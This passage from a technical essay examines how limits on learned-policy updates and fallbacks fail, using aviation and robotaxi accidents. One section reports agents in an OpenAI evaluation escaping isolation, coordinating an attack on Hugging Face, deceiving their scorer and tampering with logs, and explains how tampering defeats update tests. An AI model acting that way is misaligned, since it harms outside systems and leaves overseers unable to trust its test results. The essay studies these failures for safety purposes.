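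Developers make the same mistake if they loosen an envelope and keep relying on the old analysis. In SPoRt, raising the cap on each decision from 1.1 to 1.25 raises the bound for a 20-step episode from 6.7 times the base policy's risk to 87 times. Replacing the reference policy without repeating the safety check also loosens the limit, even though its numerical setting stays the same. An agent can also gain power without any change to its weights. If its owners tested it with permission only to read a database and later let it delete records, its weights would still be within every limit, but a mistake that used to be harmless could now destroy data.

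### Qantas flight 72: a protection that acted on false measurements

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data units began sending false values. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), in *In-flight upset* (2011), found that the flight computers pitched the aircraft down two minutes later, injuring at least 110 of the 303 passengers. The pitch-down command lasted less than two seconds, but according to FlightGlobal it threw almost everyone not wearing a seatbelt against the ceiling.

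The computers were responding to the angle of attack, the angle at which air meets the wing. A wing stalls if this angle becomes too large, so the A330 automatically lowers its nose to prevent a stall. This flight was in no danger of stalling, and the other two units were working correctly. The computers filtered out false readings by ignoring a sudden jump and using the last good value for 1.2 seconds. If a second false reading arrived exactly when that time ran out, the computers could use it as if it were correct.

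A runtime filter for a learned policy would have the same weakness. In the braking example, a sensor overstated the gap to the obstacle, so the monitor switched too late. On flight 72, a false reading triggered an unneeded protection. In both cases, the proof would cover the state the sensors reported rather than the vehicle's actual state.

A false alarm can cause the kind of accident that a fallback is meant to prevent. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes an October 2021 crash of a Pony.ai test car. A diagnostic function could mistake a harmless rounding difference for an error in the car's position. The automated driving system shut down, and the car hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds.

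### Cruise: a fallback that was wrong for the situation

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then pulled over to clear the road, dragging her underneath for about 20 feet at 7.7 miles per hour.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to investigate. Exponent found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and therefore pulled over instead of making an emergency stop, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* adds that a side camera showed the woman's legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not track her. The car was already in the lane next to the kerb and had no need to pull over,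 but it had also misjudged its position.

A simplex fallback has to be safe in every situation where the monitor may trigger it. Pulling over is often right after a minor collision, but here the safe choice depended on whether someone was under the car, which the software had not recorded. A limit on policy updates would not have helped, because the danger came from the fallback.

Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars. In its recall notice to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, it acknowledged that a car might try to pull over after a collision when it should stay where it was. Krisher (2023) reported that the new software keeps cars stationary in similar cases. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, partly because, according to the state, the company had not disclosed the dragging. Cruise never regained the permits and later gave up its robotaxi service.

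### Waymo: many fallbacks at once

Staying put can also be dangerous, particularly when many cars do it at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go, and wait for the reply.

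Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission that these requests began to arrive much faster than usual at about 5 p.m. Cars waited at dark junctions and added to the congestion until the company suspended its service at 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The cars resumed driving by themselves after more than 96% of these stops, some of which had causes other than dark traffic lights. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, gave a more critical account and counted at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve.

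According to Future Transport News, Waymo introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller incidents. Suppose ten remote workers each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 1,200 an hour. If 800 cars each ask once an hour, the workers have time to spare. If each car asks every five minutes, 9,600 requests arrive and the backlog grows by 8,400 every hour. Waymo has declined to publish how many remote workers it has per car, so outsiders cannot do this calculation with real figures.

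*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. The agency admits that its records can't fully separate the effects of the stopped cars from those of the power cut. It also warns that the risk grows with the size of the fleet.

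A guarantee for a single car would miss this problem, because one car waiting at a junction does little harm. Cohen and colleagues propose a cautious imitator that asks a person for help when it is unsure. Their theorem limits how often one system asks over its lifetime, but thousands of copies could all ask at once during an unprecedented event. Language model services that send flagged requests to an older model could likewise overload it if a faulty classifier update suddenly flagged far more requests.

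The problem returned in 2026. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026) describes Fourth of July gridlock involving Waymo cars, after which the city's mayor asked for statewide standards for emergencies and major events. In August the state approved Waymo's expansion after asking how the company would protect passengers during major disruptions, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). That approval covers passenger service and leaves road safety to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). In November the DMV ordered Waymo off California's freeways. The company linked the order to recent incidents in construction zones, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026).

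### Isolated agents that were not isolated

In July 2026, about 1,200 agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation were in contact with one another, although they ran in separate test environments and were supposed to be isolated, as Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. In the full report, which METR published in August, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe how agents coordinated an attack lasting several days on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Agents also tried to deceive the program that scored them and to tamper with logs.

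This undermines two assumptions behind update tests. The first is that test runs are independent. If 1,200 independent runs produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 0.25% with 95% confidence. If the runs share information and act as a group, they may provide little more evidence than a single run. At the same confidence level, one successful run shows only that the failure rate is below 95%.

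The second assumption is that the model cannot interfere with its own tests. An agent that can alter its tests or their records could get a bad update approved however strict the statistics are, even under Wu and colleagues' lifetime error budget. Limits on actions also assume that agents act in isolation, since a filter that judges each agent separately may allow a series of steps that are harmful only in combination.

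### Four kinds of failure

These failures fall into four kinds, although some cases involve more than one:

- The specification left out the harm. Waymo's cars waited as their designers intended, but the rule they followed did not prevent a whole fleet from blocking the streets.
- The model of the world was wrong. Ariane 5 flew a trajectory that its navigation software could not handle, and OpenAI's agents were not isolated.
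- The monitor was wrong. This happened on Qantas flight 72 and in the Pony.ai and Cruise cars.
- Someone moved the limit. Boeing gave MCAS more power without repeating the safety analysis.

The table shows how each kind would affect the four main ways of limiting updates.

| What goes wrong | Certified weight region | KL limit | Switching to a fallback | Update tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The specification leaves out the harm | No protection | Some protection, because it limits all changes in behaviour | No protection | No protection unless a tester happens to notice |
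| The model of the world is wrong | The proof covers the wrong states or actions | The base policy may itself be unsafe in the new conditions | The fallback may start too late or do harm | Results may not apply in use |
| The monitor is wrong | Still valid, because it needs no monitor | Still valid if enforced, but checks during training may miss a large change | No protection | Bad updates may pass |
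| Someone moves the limit | The old proof does not cover the larger region | The policy can keep moving away from the original | The system may reach states where the fallback no longer works | Small losses can add up |

A limit on departure is the only one of the four that offers some protection against harms nobody thought of. A cap on the policy ratio for whole episodes protects best, because it applies to every harm, listed or not. The KL limits that language model developers use are much weaker and help little in novel situations.

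A certified region and a runtime filter are worth combining because a faulty monitor defeats only the filter. If a sensor fault stops the filter from intervening, a certified policy may still choose safely, provided it does not rely on the same sensor. But a wrong model of the world can make all four limits fail at once. If nobody knows that a building has a second stairwell, the stairwell will be missing from the certificate's list of states, the filter's map and the tests.

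Moving the limit can also defeat all four, but developers can prevent this more easily because they decide when to move it and can repeat the original check each time. A rule requiring them to repeat the check would not have prevented the Ariane 5 failure, because nobody knew the rocket would exceed a limit in the software.

### What the failures say about the methods

Defenders of these methods can argue that the accidents justify more careful assurance, since investigators often blame people for not following the methods. Lions found that engineers could have exposed the fault by testing the navigation units on the ground with simulated signals. Boeing could have repeated its safety assessments after it expanded MCAS.

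Accident reports also leave out most of the successes. Lions says Ariane's reviews dealt with thousands of problems before launch. The ATSB called the A330's filter for false readings "generally very effective", and Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive* reports that a flaw in the filter's design caused only one known dive in more than 28 million flight hours. During the power cut in San Francisco, Waymo's cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 junctions where the traffic lights were out, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Automatic systems have also saved fighter pilots from hitting the ground, but these rescues get much less attention than crashes.

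However, following the rules was not always enough. KTVQ's *House panel blasts Boeing and FAA over fatal 737 Max crashes* quotes congressional investigators who concluded that the 737 MAX complied with existing standards and was still unsafe. The Ariane partners had discussed which variables to protect and agreed to leave out the new trajectory, and Lions considered their reasons for simulating the units technically valid. Developers have to identify a missing test before an accident, when it is harder to see. A certificate for a learned policy therefore depends on the judgement of whoever decides what it should cover.

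The cases are good evidence that each kind of failure can happen, but because of how they were selected, they don't show how often checked limits fail or whether learned policies would fail more often than hand-written software.

### What engineers changed afterwards

Lions recommended including trajectory data in specifications and tests, and identifying every assumption the software made about the values it would receive. He also wanted sensors to keep sending their best estimate after an error instead of shutting down. *Spec2Weights* includes a similar safeguard for small learned networks, an input guard. For a language model, software can check simple assumptions, such as which program runs the weights and which tools the model can use. Checking whether a new request resembles those in the safety tests is much harder, because nobody has a measure of similarity that reliably tracks danger.

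The FAA required design changes before the 737 MAX could carry passengers again, according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures for deadly 737 Max plane*. The revised MCAS compares two sensors, normally acts only once per event, and leaves the pilots enough control to override it. Developers of AI agents could similarly repeat their safety analysis whenever an agent gains a new permission, even if its weights stay the same. The FDA's change plans partly follow this approach, because they cannot cover a new intended use. A limit based only on weights or KL divergence would not detect a new permission, because granting one changes neither.

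After flight 72, Airbus redesigned its algorithm so that false data from any one of the three units could not affect it, according to ATSB (2011). Investigators never found the cause of the false readings, so the redesign protects against bad data whatever its source. Using several monitors for a language model can give similar protection, but only if the monitors make different mistakes. If two monitors each miss 5% of dangerous actions and their misses are independent, both miss only 0.25%. If both are built on the same base model and miss the same actions, the second adds no protection, as with Ariane's backup unit. Developers can measure this overlap by testing both monitors on the same dangerous actions and counting how many get past both.

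Waymo now has an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* explains that the company can also tell its cars about a regional power cut, so they no longer need to ask for confirmation at each light. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants rules that guarantee backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Companies that run language models could apply the same lesson by testing their fallbacks with far more requests than they get on a normal day.

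California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) also sets out tighter rules. Companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds and direct cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes. When a driverless car gets stuck in traffic and a person has to move it, the company must also report whether other cars from its fleet were stuck at the same time. A similar report for AI agents would help regulators distinguish a single faulty agent from a failure that affects many copies.

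After the July 2026 incident, METR called for independent investigations into the root causes of AI misbehaviour. According to The Decoder, investigators would examine whether the behaviour came from particular reinforcement learning runs and whether the developer's planned remedies would reliably address the causes. A full investigation could take weeks or months and would require deep access to the developer's systems. For their first report, Wijk and colleagues spent a total of six days at OpenAI.
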